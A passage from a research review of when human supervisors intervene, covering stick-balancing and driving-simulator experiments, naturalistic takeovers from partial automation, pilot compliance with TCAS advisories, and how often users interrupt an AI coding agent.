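An error of 14 percent is much too small to explain the scatter in the 2014 action points. An operator who meant to act at 5 degrees would act between about 4.3 and 5.7. The comparison is approximate, because Kovacs and colleagues assume continuous control without pauses and treat each person's error as constant rather than varying from moment to moment. Still, it supports Zgonnikov and colleagues' view that the limits of perception do not determine when people act. If there is a threshold, most of the scatter must come from timing or from the stick's lean at the start of the wait.

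### From balancing a stick to supervising a machine

The participants in these experiments were few and mostly young. Ten people provided the action points that three models were fitted to. The delay measurements come from male students aged 19 to 25, and the beginners tested by Kovacs and colleagues had an average age of 23. Thousands of corrections by ten people can show how those ten behave, but not how much operators in general differ. Designers need that information to allow for the slowest operators.

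Participants also had little reason to avoid an occasional very late correction, because after a fall they clicked a button and carried on. Someone supervising a car might intervene earlier because a late response could be fatal, or might hesitate longer because an unnecessary intervention could also cause a crash. Experiments with a virtual stick cannot measure either effect.

The 2014 paper counts the roughly 470 falls but does not separate those in which the participant moved too late from those in which the movement was too weak or went the wrong way. *In a visual inverted pendulum balancing task avoiding impending falls gets harder* compares safe balancing with impending falls that people avoided and ones that they did not. Corrective and destabilising movements occurred at different rates in the three situations, and age groups differed most when a fall was imminent. A control onset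 that comes in time can therefore still destabilise the stick.

Attention is a larger obstacle to applying the results. The fast stick needed a correction every second or so, which left no time for minds to wander. Even the slow stick, which was meant to be boring, kept people moving the mouse about half the time. They paused only briefly and stayed fully engaged in the task. A supervisor, however, may wait an hour and may be looking elsewhere when the error begins.

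Finally, the task involved no automation. The participants knew that the stick would fall unless they acted, so they never had to judge, as a supervisor does, whether the machine would correct itself.

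## Driving-simulator experiments: automation that fails without warning

Driving-simulator experiments resemble supervision more closely than virtual-stick experiments do, because some include automation that the driver has to watch. However, one of the most direct comparisons of threshold and evidence-accumulation models used drivers who were steering by hand.

Markkula and colleagues recorded 15 members of the public keeping their lane on a straight rural road at about 97 kilometres per hour, for half an hour in total. About 1.1 short steering adjustments per second were enough to reproduce the recordings closely. Reproducing the steering of eight professional test drivers, who circled on packed snow near the limit of grip, took about two per second. On the straight road, the wheel angle stayed the same from one sample to the next 91 percent of the time. That figure exaggerates how still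 the drivers were, because the sensor measured the angle in steps of 0.1 degrees, 60 times a second. A wheel turning steadily at 1 degree per second would have appeared motionless in 83 percent of the samples.

Markkula and colleagues compared two models that respond to prediction error, the part of the steering error that earlier corrections do not explain. The accumulator model sums this error, while the threshold model starts an adjustment as soon as the error plus momentary noise exceeds a set value, provided a minimum pause has passed. They tuned each model so that half an hour of simulated lane-keeping matched the drivers as closely as possible in how often an adjustment of a given size followed a pause of a given length. The remaining mismatch, measured by a chi-square score (lower is better), was 451 for the accumulator and 593 for the threshold model, although the threshold model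 had one more adjustable parameter. The threshold model made too many adjustments just after the minimum pause and did not reproduce the large adjustments that drivers sometimes made after a long pause.

Markkula and colleagues call this result tentative, with good reason. They fitted one set of parameters to all 15 drivers together, so a few drivers who steer rarely but firmly could have produced those large, late adjustments. The noise in their threshold model also changes from moment to moment. They did not test a threshold that drifts slowly or a fixed threshold with a variable delay, either of which might have fit the data better.

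### Cruise control that does not brake

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues studied drivers using cruise control. Their 49 participants, 37 men and 12 women aged 19 to 63, sat in a Volvo cabin on a moving platform and followed a white van at 100 kilometres per hour. In the first drive, which lasted about 25 minutes, they used ordinary cruise control, which holds the speed regardless of the van. In the second, they used adaptive cruise control, which normally brakes to keep a gap of 2.5 seconds.

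The van braked six times in each drive. In the second drive, the adaptive system handled four of these events but failed without warning in the third and sixth. In those two events the van decelerated at 3.0, 3.5 or 4.0 metres per second squared, depending on the group, and a barrier beside the lane discouraged drivers from steering round the van. Each driver's reaction to a failure could be compared with their reaction to equally hard braking under ordinary cruise control.

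Drivers braked much later when the adaptive system failed, and their reaction times varied more. In both drives, they reacted faster when the van braked harder. Repetition made no significant difference with ordinary cruise control, but with the adaptive system drivers reacted faster to the second failure than to the first, apparently because the first failure had made them trust the system less.

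### Expecting the car to brake, or reacting more weakly

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues compared two explanations for the delay, and both are accumulation models. The driver sums unexpected looming, meaning the difference between how fast the van grows in view and how fast the driver expects it to grow:

dx/dt = k(p − p̂) − m + noise.

Here p is the looming, p̂ is the expected looming, k is the gain, and m is all other evidence for or against braking. The driver brakes when x reaches 1. With ordinary cruise control the driver expects no looming, so p̂ is zero.

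In the *looming-prediction model*, a driver using adaptive cruise control expects the looming that a working system would allow. Only looming beyond this counts as evidence, and there is little of it at first. The *lower-gain model* assumes that watching a machine makes people less alert. The driver still expects no looming, but the gain k is smaller, so evidence builds up more slowly from the same looming.

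The equation has a simple meaning if m and the noise are left out. Looming is the closing speed divided by the gap, and its sum over time is the natural logarithm of the starting gap divided by the present gap. When a driver expects no looming, x therefore reaches 1 when

gap = starting gap × exp(−1/k).

With k at 4.8, the value fitted to the drive with ordinary cruise control, the driver brakes when the gap has shrunk by 19 percent, however hard the van is braking. The looming-prediction model applies the same rule but compares the real gap with the one a working system would have kept. That gap shrinks too, because adaptive cruise control lets the van come closer while it slows down, so the real gap takes longer to fall 19 percent short. In the lower-gain model, the fitted k is 1.6 and the driver waits until almost half of the starting gap has gone.

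For a van that slows at 3.5 metres per second squared, the fitted values imply a reaction time of roughly 2.8 seconds with ordinary cruise control and 4.5 seconds when the adaptive system fails. The driver using ordinary cruise control therefore begins braking 5.6 seconds from a collision at the current closing speed, while the driver whose adaptive system fails begins only 2.2 seconds from one.

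### Where the predictions missed

Before the experiment, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues predicted its results with parameters from five earlier studies of manual driving. They were right that harder braking would shorten reaction times and that automation would lengthen them, but the predicted times were 0.7 to 0.9 seconds too long.

The earlier studies had measured only the first braking event, which surprised the driver. In the new experiment the van braked repeatedly, always where the road narrowed to one lane, and drivers had practised on six braking events before they first used the adaptive system. Expectation probably explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, because in the earlier studies the other vehicle had just cut in and generally braked harder.

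After refitting, the lower-gain model described the failures better than the looming-prediction model, scoring 260.4 against 266.4 on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. The looming-prediction model apparently did worse because it produced too little variation between responses. This may be due to its simplifying assumption that every driver knows exactly how the adaptive system brakes, whereas people who had used the system for a few minutes must have differed in how they expected it to brake.

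The looming-prediction model predicted the average reaction times to the failures using unchanged parameters from ordinary cruise control, whereas the lower-gain model needed a new value of k. Drivers' own accounts also favour the looming-prediction model. When asked afterwards what had first alerted them, 27 of the 49 said that the car had not slowed as they expected, and another 12 said that the van had come closer than they expected. Hindsight may have influenced these answers, but lower alertness was never measured, and less than half an hour with the system may have been too short to produce it.

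The lower-gain model predicts that the extra delay under automation shrinks as the van brakes harder. The experiment found no significant change of this kind, but that result is not decisive. The fitted values predict a difference of only about a quarter of a second between the gentlest and the hardest failure, which a study of 49 drivers in three groups could easily miss, and the observed differences tended in the predicted direction. The two explanations are also compatible, since a driver can both trust the system and be drowsy.

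Nine drivers reported no failure. The analysis includes braking times for all 49 participants, so these nine apparently braked in time without realising that anything had gone wrong with the car. Drivers can intervene just because the gap looks wrong, without first diagnosing a fault.

None of this favours accumulation over a threshold. Summed looming depends only on how much the gap has shrunk, so a driver who brakes when the gap is a fifth shorter than it should be could be summing looming or applying a limit to the gap. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues did not fit a threshold model to their drivers' responses. Their experiment does show that a fixed reaction time describes supervising drivers poorly.

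A project at Safe-D, an American university centre for transport safety, reached a similar conclusion about platooning, in which automated cars follow each other closely. In its simulator, drivers' performance depended more on how critical the situation was than on the type of alert. *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (2021), the project's report, found that models based on looming described drivers' responses better than models based on a standard reaction time. The report drew on recorded crashes and near-crashes as well as the simulator.

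### Twenty-eight ways to leave the road

Mole and colleagues covered a much wider range of failures in their lane-drift experiment. They graded each failure by its *time to lane crossing*, which is how long the car would take to reach the road edge if nobody steered. They also used the time to lane crossing at takeover to measure the driver's remaining safety margin.

Twenty University of Leeds staff and students took part, with an average age of 25. The analysis excludes one who kept moving the wheel while the automation was steering. Four of the 28 failure conditions were repeated to show how consistent each driver was. These left 2.2, 4.7, 7.1 or 9.6 seconds before the car would reach the road edge. The other 24 left between 3 and 19.5 seconds and began at different moments, which kept the failures hard to predict. Each driver completed 192 trials of 15 seconds, half of them with the added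 memory task.

The design distinguishes two simple accounts of when drivers take over. In the first, a driver always takes over at the same safety margin, say 1.5 seconds from the edge, whether the failure is severe or gentle. A graph of the margin at takeover against the time available at the start then has a slope of 0. In the second, the driver has a fixed reaction time, so each extra second available adds a second to the margin, and the slope is 1.

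The slope Mole and colleagues found was 0.36, with a 95 percent range of 0.32 to 0.41. For every extra second available, drivers used 0.64 seconds to wait and kept 0.36 in reserve. The fitted line for driving without the memory task gives these averages:

| Time to lane crossing when the failure begins | Reaction time | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
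| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may be responding to accumulated error, since they took over at a safer point when the error grew slowly. That is possible, but a threshold model can produce the same pattern.

Rearranging the fitted line shows that reaction time plus a third of a second equals 64 percent of the time to lane crossing. The car's sideways displacement grows roughly with the square of time, so at that point it has covered 0.64², or 41 percent, of the 1.5 metres from the middle of the road to the edge. The average driver therefore took over about a third of a second before the car would have been 60 centimetres off the middle, however severe the failure was. A driver who looks slightly ahead and has a fixed limit for sideways position would do the same.

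A driver who accumulates heading error would do the same, because a car's sideways displacement is its heading error summed over time and multiplied by its speed. In this experiment, a bound on accumulated heading error is therefore nearly the same rule as a threshold on displacement. Separating them would require failures that begin with the car already off its line, as in the steering test that Goodridge and colleagues derived. The results do count against a model in which the driver sums the displacement itself. That model predicts a wait only 2.6 times as long in the gentlest of the four repeated failures as in the most severe one, but the real drivers waited about five times as long.

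### How random the takeovers were

The spread of reaction times is more informative about noise-driven models than the averages are. For a typical driver facing the same failure repeatedly, the fitted standard deviation is 0.18 seconds in the most severe of the four failures and 0.74 seconds in the gentlest. That is 13 to 17 percent of the average reaction time.

The simplest noise-driven operator would be far less consistent than these drivers. If the hazard rate rose in proportion to heading error, the standard deviation of takeover time would be 52 percent of the average. If it rose in proportion to displacement, the figure would be 36 percent. To match these drivers, the hazard rate would have to rise with about the third or fourth power of displacement, which would make the operator behave much like one with a blurred threshold. Chance clearly affects when supervisors act, but among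 these attentive drivers it shifted takeover by fractions of a second.

Response times also varied more after gentle failures, and their spread grew almost in proportion to the time available. A gentle failure gives drivers more time, but they spend part of the extra time waiting, and the greater variability offsets another part of it.

### Who leaves the road

Mole and colleagues used these averages and spreads to simulate new drivers. From the simulations, they estimated that when a failure leaves 2 seconds before the car reaches the edge, a driver has a 1.3 percent risk of taking over too late, with less than half a second left.

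It might seem that these late takeovers are mostly unlucky moments in the lives of ordinary drivers, since 61 percent of the variability lies within the same person. A short calculation suggests otherwise. For a driver who is average in every respect and has no memory task, the published estimates give:

average time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × 2 = 1.05 s

standard deviation = 0.0846 × 2^0.96 ≈ 0.165 s

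distance from the limit = (1.05 − 0.5)/0.165 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations

In a normal distribution, only about 0.04 percent of values lie that far below the average, so the average driver would be too late in about 1 failure in 2,400, some 30 times less often than the simulated population. Most of the 1.3 percent must therefore come from differences between drivers, with a small contribution from uncertainty in the estimates. An equally consistent driver who usually has 0.7 seconds left, instead of 1.05, would be too late about 11 percent of the time.

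This changes what the 61 percent means for safety. Screening out slow drivers would do little to reduce the ordinary scatter, but it could prevent most of the late takeovers in a failure this severe if the same people are reliably slow. That is uncertain because 19 drivers are too few to describe the slowest part of a population. The result also assumes that the normal distribution holds far from its centre.

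The mental load from the memory task affects every driver. It raises the simulated population's risk to 4.4 percent, and even the average driver's risk rises from 0.04 percent to a little under 1 percent.

The half-second limit is also a judgement. In the experiment, the smallest margin from which a driver stayed on the road was 0.46 seconds, but some drivers left the road after taking over with larger margins, in one case 0.9 seconds. A stricter limit would raise all these percentages. The predictions for gentle failures are even less reliable. The simulated risk levels off at about 0.5 percent when more than 4 seconds are available, because the fitted spread grows without bound, which Mole and colleagues consider implausible.

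### One second later

Mole and colleagues then asked what would happen if the failure surprised the driver. They took two bends built to British design standards and supposed that the automation stopped turning and the car went straight on. A car at 60 miles per hour would leave its lane after 1.6 seconds on a rural bend with a radius of 500 metres, and a car at 70 miles per hour would leave its lane after 2.7 seconds on a motorway bend with a radius of 2,000 metres. If drivers reacted one second later than they did in the experiment, more than 75 percent of these failures would end with the car outside the lane.

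The jump is so large because the delay reduces even the average driver's margin to less than the half-second limit. On the motorway bend, the average driver in the experiment would have taken over with 1.3 seconds to spare. A one-second delay would leave only 0.3 seconds, and on the rural bend it would leave none. With so little time left, selecting quicker drivers would achieve little.

The one-second figure comes from research on takeover requests, and nobody has shown that surprise adds the same delay when automation fails silently. The added delay could be shorter, because a car that suddenly heads for the verge is hard to ignore, or longer, because no signal prompts the driver to look up. Even a delay of less than a second increases the risk, which rises at an increasing rate as the delay grows.

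### When the car asks for help

Many more experiments have studied takeover requests than silent failures. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) brought together 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. It compared conditions within the same study, compared different studies, and then combined both approaches in one statistical model.

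In all three methods, takeovers were faster when the situation was more urgent and when drivers had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet or doing any visual task. They responded faster when the takeover request included a sound or vibration than when it was only visual or there was no request. Age had no consistent effect. When takeovers were slower on average, their timing also varied more, as in the lane-drift experiment.

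Takeover times vary so widely that a single one means little by itself. In one study, drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car counted down from 60 seconds and drivers took control after 19.8 seconds. The drivers in the second study obviously could have acted sooner but chose not to, so Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

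An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds with a time budget of 3 seconds, 2.05 with 4, 2.69 with 6 and 3.04 with 7. Drivers waited a little under half a second longer for each extra second of budget, compared with 0.64 seconds in the silent drifts. The comparison is crude because the averages come from different experiments, and the reasons for waiting are probably different too. In a gentle silent drift, the evidence that something is wrong appears late. A takeover request alerts every driver immediately, so much of the additional delay must be deliberate or spent checking the road.

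Drivers also do not use all the time they are given. Liang and colleagues' review tabulates a 2024 experiment with time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, in which average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds respectively. In another experiment in the table, by Körber and colleagues, heavy traffic added about 0.9 seconds for young drivers, whereas a phone conversation in light traffic added only about 0.2. Looking for a safe gap seems to have delayed them more than talking did.

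Researchers recommend time budgets much longer than the takeover times they measure. From the studies in their table, Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, with a further 6 seconds before the automation reaches its limit. On average, drivers thus first touch the wheel or pedal less than a third of the way through the time researchers thought sufficient. A driver who has just begun to steer may still be working out what is going on. In the silent failures studied by Mole and colleagues, even the gentlest of the four repeated drifts left less than 4 seconds after the average takeover.

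In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) tested time budgets for taking over of 4, 8 and 12 seconds and different positions for the visual warning, in two studies with 66 participations in all. They recommend longer budgets for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings and shorter ones for hazards in simple surroundings. Their drivers took over by pressing a button on the wheel. This is closer to the paddle used by Mole and colleagues than to the first steering or braking input that Liang and colleagues count, so the reaction times are not interchangeable with those in the review.

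### Modelling the seconds after takeover

Some of the newest models cover what happens just after control onset. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to predict how well a driver will handle the car in the first seconds after taking over. Their simulated driver misjudges distances, especially to cars far away, is averse to objects that loom quickly, and carries out each steering or pedal command after a delay. A learning algorithm trains this driver on simulated motorways until it drives as well as these limits allow.

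The model then adapts to the individual driver. It simulates many drivers with different levels of misjudgement, aversion and delay, compares their driving with what the person has just done, and gives more weight to the ones that match. In an experiment with 41 people aged 20 to 35, who had to brake and change lanes before a work zone, this adaptive version detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than versions that did not adapt. The inferred parameters also changed with the drivers' eye measurements.

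The model learns about a driver only from the driver's own actions, so it cannot predict when a passive supervisor will step in. In the experiment, control passed to the driver at the first press of the brake pedal, and Sun and colleagues take that moment as given. The takeover model of Sheng and colleagues, also from 2026, does address this timing. Combining the two kinds of model would be useful because a driver who starts late faces a harder situation, but it would still require realistic data on when drivers start.

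### Failures that drivers expect

Simulators can make reaction times slower or faster than they would be on a real road. Mole and colleagues used a stationary simulator with no engine or road noise, so drivers could not feel or hear the car begin to drift, which may have slowed their reactions. Other conditions may have sped them up. There was no traffic and little to look at except the road, and drivers kept their hands on the wheel within reach of the paddle, even while they pressed a button for the memory task. Almost all the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected also used simulators, and Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially.

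Repeated failures are a more serious problem. A participant who meets a fault every 15 seconds expects the next one and has little to decide except how long to wait before intervening. A driver whose car has steered faultlessly for months also has to consider that nothing may be wrong, which is nearly always the case.

Each model can accommodate this difference. Expecting a fault might lower a driver's threshold, raise the hazard rate at every size of error, or reduce the evidence needed before acting. In the looming-prediction model, the driver would no longer count on the car to brake. A model fitted to drivers who expect failures therefore has the wrong parameters for drivers who do not, even if its mechanism is right. The advance predictions of Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues erred in the opposite direction by applying parameters from surprised drivers to people who had learned what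 was coming.

Long experience with reliable automation may matter even more than surprise. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues accepted only people who did not use adaptive cruise control in their regular car, and showed them two braking events that the system handled correctly before the first failure. Years of such events could strengthen drivers' expectation that the car will brake, and long uneventful drives could reduce their attention. Both explanations tested in the study would then predict longer delays than those measured.

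More trials cannot solve this. To measure how much one driver's timing varies, an experimenter has to repeat the failure, but by the second or third repetition the driver is waiting for it. Using a single failure per person preserves the surprise, but the experimenter then cannot tell whether someone who reacted late is always slow or happened to be slow that time.

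## Records from real driving, flying and software use

Records of drivers on ordinary roads, and of pilots and programmers at work, capture surprised reactions that are hard to reproduce in simulators, where people expect the experimenter to introduce failures. Some of these records cover thousands of interventions. But researchers can't control when a problem starts, and they often don't know when it started.

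### Braking in real emergencies

*A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström, Lodin and colleagues, 2016) made an influential case against fixed reaction times, using recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes on real roads in which a car, truck or bus closed on the vehicle ahead. The researchers fitted a few straight lines to each driver's deceleration to find when the driver began to brake and how quickly the braking built up. When the situation was more urgent, as measured by looming, drivers reacted faster and increased their braking more quickly.

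Markkula and colleagues argue that this kind of braking is a fairly quick response to looming that appears late, rather than a slow reaction to a starting point chosen by the researcher. They suggest a looming threshold and evidence accumulation as possible mechanisms, so the study is evidence against a fixed reaction time but does not distinguish between the two mechanisms.

The sample also over-represents late responses, because it leaves out drivers who slowed early enough to avoid a near-crash. Larger collections of everyday driving would help, but Liu, Engström and Markkula point out in *Automated Brake Onset Detection in Naturalistic Driving Data* that researchers usually find the moment of response by hand or from pedal signals, which large collections may lack.

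### Takeovers on ordinary roads

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking over from partial automation in 99 car models, mostly in North America. Each clip runs from 10 seconds before the automation disengaged to 10 seconds after. The cars were fitted with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, which was either driving or recording while the carmaker's own system drove. Many of the drivers volunteered their recordings, and people who install such a system are probably not typical drivers.

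About 60 percent of these takeovers had nothing to do with an error, because the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for something like a red light. Wang and Zhou watched the videos and removed these cases and unclear ones, leaving 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane-keeping or car-following. When their team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79 percent of the time, so some planned manoeuvres probably remain in the data.

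In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. This is weak evidence of how alert the drivers were, because pressing the brake commonly switches the automation off, so the pedal moves first. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds. In other cases, the driver may have cancelled with a button and braked afterwards, or the system may have disengaged by itself. The moment of disengagement is close to control onset in most cases, but it does not always mark a driver's decision.

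### Margins that keep shrinking

Taking over did not immediately make the situation safer. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 percent of them, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. For takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

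Wang and Zhou give an equation that helps to interpret this. If s is the gap, c is the closing speed and b is how much harder the driver is braking than the car ahead, the time to collision (TTC) changes at the rate

dTTC/dt = −1 + s·b/c².

With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 6 metres per second, the time to collision is 5 seconds. It stops falling only when braking reduces the closing speed by more than 1.2 metres per second squared, which is the square of the closing speed divided by the gap. Half that much braking, if applied at once and held, would be just enough to avoid a collision. The time to collision can therefore keep falling even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid one. If it has been falling steadily up to disengagement, it is almost certain to reach a lower minimum afterwards unless the driver is already braking hard enough to stop the fall.

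Most of the takeovers were also far from emergencies. When the car was closing on another, the median minimum time to collision in the five seconds after disengagement was 8.7 seconds. In the cruise-control failures that Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues simulated, the fitted driver model began braking when the time to collision was about 2 seconds. Real drivers may act earlier, or mild conflicts may be much more common than such severe failures.

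Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers they had selected for small margins, abrupt movement or a strong response. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on the one ahead, and in 40 percent of that group the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after takeover. In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, the recorded signals showed the car ahead late, inconsistently or not at all, although it was visible in the video. These look like silent failures, but the recordings do not show what the carmaker's own system had detected.

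### A hazard model of takeover

To study what leads up to a takeover, Wang and Zhou needed a standard for how the car should have been moving. They took 822 cases in which the driver continued to follow the same car for at least five seconds after takeover, and fitted a formula to the braking:

deceleration = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^(−0.22) × looming,

where v is speed in metres per second and s is the gap in metres. The formula uses the gap and looming from about a third of a second earlier. At 25 metres per second, with a gap of 30 metres and looming of 0.1 per second, it gives a deceleration of about 1.6 metres per second squared.

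They then applied the formula to the period before takeover. For each moment, they simulated how a human would have driven from one second earlier and compared the result with what the automation had done. *Excess looming* is the amount by which the real looming exceeds the simulated looming, or zero if it does not. This resembles the looming-prediction model of Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, in which only unexpected looming counts as evidence. However, the simulation is based on how people typically brake after a takeover, which may differ from what a particular driver expects of the automation.

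The main analysis covers 1,887 episodes in which the car began closing on another without any driver input in the preceding three seconds. Wang and Zhou followed each episode for up to three seconds and divided it into quarter-second intervals. For each interval, their model estimates h, the hazard rate of disengagement, expressed as a probability per quarter-second. Simplified slightly, the equation is

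ln[h/(1 − h)] = α(time since closing began) + f₁(closing speed) + f₂(looming) + β₃ × (rate of change of looming) + β₄ × (excess looming) + controls.

The left side is the log odds of disengagement. The functions α, f₁ and f₂ are flexible curves fitted to the data, and the controls include the car's speed.

The automation disengaged in 308 of the episodes. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming raised the odds of disengagement in the next interval by about 20 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 10 to 31 percent. That is a large increase in looming, since excess looming was below 0.015 per second in 90 percent of intervals. With 308 disengagements in about 17,000 intervals, the average probability per interval was 1.8 percent, and a 20 percent increase in the odds raises it to about 2.2 percent. These probabilities depend on how many comparison episodes Wang and Zhou sampled,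 so they are not the rate at which drivers take over on the road.

Excess looming improved prediction only slightly. Given one random interval that ended in disengagement and one that did not, the model assigned the higher risk to the first 75.6 percent of the time without excess looming and 76.5 percent with it. A more flexible model that used recent speeds and distances directly did about as well. The main benefit of excess looming is that it is easier to interpret.

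The driver braked first in 209 of the 308 disengagements and used the accelerator or steering first in 33. In another 54, the only recorded input came more than two seconds before disengagement, and in the remaining 12 no input was recorded. When Wang and Zhou used the first pedal input as the event instead, the result was almost identical, so the association applies to control onset.

### Why the model fits several theories

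Although the equation has the form of a noise-driven model, in which the chance of acting rises with the control error, a hazard rate can also describe a threshold process. If each driver had a fixed looming threshold but the thresholds differed between drivers, each driver would act predictably, yet the chance of a takeover across the group would rise smoothly with looming. The 308 disengagements and the comparison episodes come from 182 drivers. That is an average of fewer than two disengagements per driver, too few to distinguish consistent drivers with different thresholds from drivers who each act at random.

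Evidence accumulation also fits, because excess looming depends on the past second as well as the present, and a driver who accumulates evidence should be influenced by the recent past. But so should a driver with a threshold and a reaction delay. Adding raw measurements from the previous second to the model without excess looming gave a score of 74.5 percent, slightly worse than leaving them out. History may matter little, or the added variables may have fitted quirks of the drivers used to build the model that did not carry over to new drivers.

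The results count against a fixed reaction time measured from the start of closing, because looming is associated with disengagement even after the model accounts for elapsed time. This conclusion should be treated with caution because Wang and Zhou chose the start of an episode differently for takeover and comparison episodes, and the cars were typically slower at the start of the takeover episodes. To distinguish the remaining theories, researchers would need many takeovers per driver and continuous recordings of the driving in between.

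### Pilots who receive an explicit instruction

Aviation records show when an operator was supposed to act, whether or not the operator did. Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which monitors nearby aircraft. If one comes too close, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to the pilot to climb, descend or level off. This resembles a takeover request more than a silent failure, because the system has detected the danger and chosen the response.

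Under the standard, the pilot should begin responding within 5 seconds and then accelerate up or down at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft in level flight would take another 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS times its advisories on the assumption that pilots respond this way, but they often don't. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites a study of the Boston area in which pilots met the assumptions in only 13 percent of cases. In 64 percent they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too weakly, and in 23 percent the aircraft moved in the opposite direction.

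Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. An aircraft's transponder automatically reports an advisory to the ground, so the recordings include advisories that pilots ignored. They could assess 1,032 of the 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds.

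By a strict measure, pilots had followed 38 percent of these advisories after 8 seconds and, among advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, 55 percent after 12. This measure requires the aircraft to have reached the new vertical speed, which is sometimes impossible within 8 seconds even for a pilot who meets the standard. A second measure also counts pilots who are on their way to that speed. By that measure, compliance was 55 percent after 8 seconds and 54 percent after 12. By either measure, pilots followed at most about a third of climb and descend advisories.

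The choice of measure matters even more for apparent mistakes. Under the strict measure, 34 percent of responses after 8 seconds were opposite to the instruction. Most of these were aircraft that were still climbing or descending after TCAS had told them to level off. Under the second measure, which counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction, the figure is 1 percent.

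### Slow pilots and pilots who do not respond

Michalski and Drozdowski compared each aircraft at 8 and 12 seconds, which helps show whether pilots who had not responded by 8 seconds were merely slow. The table combines their figures from the second measure. The level-off row includes only advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds.

| Advisory | No response after 8 s | Still active after 12 s | Moving as instructed by then |
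|---|---|---|---|
| Climb or descend | 63 of 270 | 41 | 1 |
| Level off | 14 of 624 | 14 | 11 |

After 8 seconds, 63 of 270 pilots had not responded to a climb or descend advisory. If every pilot had the same constant hazard rate for responding, about half of the rest would start in the next 4 seconds, or about 21 of the 41. Only one did, while four moved the wrong way and 36 still had not responded. Most of these pilots were therefore not in the slow tail of a single distribution. They had probably decided not to follow the advisory or had not registered it, and a few more seconds would have changed little.

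The level-off advisories look different, but the late responses may just be level-offs that the pilots had already planned. TCAS often issues these advisories to aircraft approaching their intended level-off altitude. A pilot who ignored the advisory would reduce the vertical speed a few seconds later anyway, which would look like compliance in the radar data.

Aircraft in level flight provide a clearer test, because any substantial climb or descent is a change from what they were already doing. Among 38 level aircraft that received a climb or descend advisory, 24 showed no detectable response after 8 seconds. The sample is small, but it suggests that compliance figures for aircraft already climbing or descending include some pilots who would have flown the same way without an advisory.

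Pilots can reasonably ignore some advisories. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, cite an analysis in which 51 percent of US advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. American crews may disregard an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, or if they believe following it would be dangerous.

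Londner and Moss used radar records of 80,955 climb and descend advisories in the United States to study what makes pilots more likely to respond. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, which is much more lenient than the standard. The chance of a response depended most directly on five features of the encounter, including the distance to the other aircraft and whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's existing climb or descent. A simulation that gives every pilot the same chance of responding may therefore underestimate collision risk, because pilots may respond less often in dangerous encounters.

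Neither set of radar records can provide a distribution of response times, because the European system updates every 4 seconds and most of the American radars every 4.6, about as long as the delay the standard allows. Onboard recorders are more precise. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned in 2025 to give participating airlines measures of compliance based on their own flight data, and it lists response time among the improvements. Until such data are available, aviation records are a more reliable guide to how often operators act on an instruction than to how quickly they do so.

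### Interrupting a software agent

Programmers increasingly supervise software agents, AI systems that can take actions such as editing files and running code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A *turn* starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted around 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9 percent.

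More experienced users were also more likely to let the agent run without approvals. The default settings require the user to approve every action, but users can turn this off. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary.

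An increase from 5 to 9 percent per turn does not prove that users became quicker to intervene. If users interrupt at a constant hazard rate, they are more likely to interrupt a longer turn, and turns 84 percent longer would account for the whole increase. Anthropic does not report how turn length changes with experience. It mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would also require more input.

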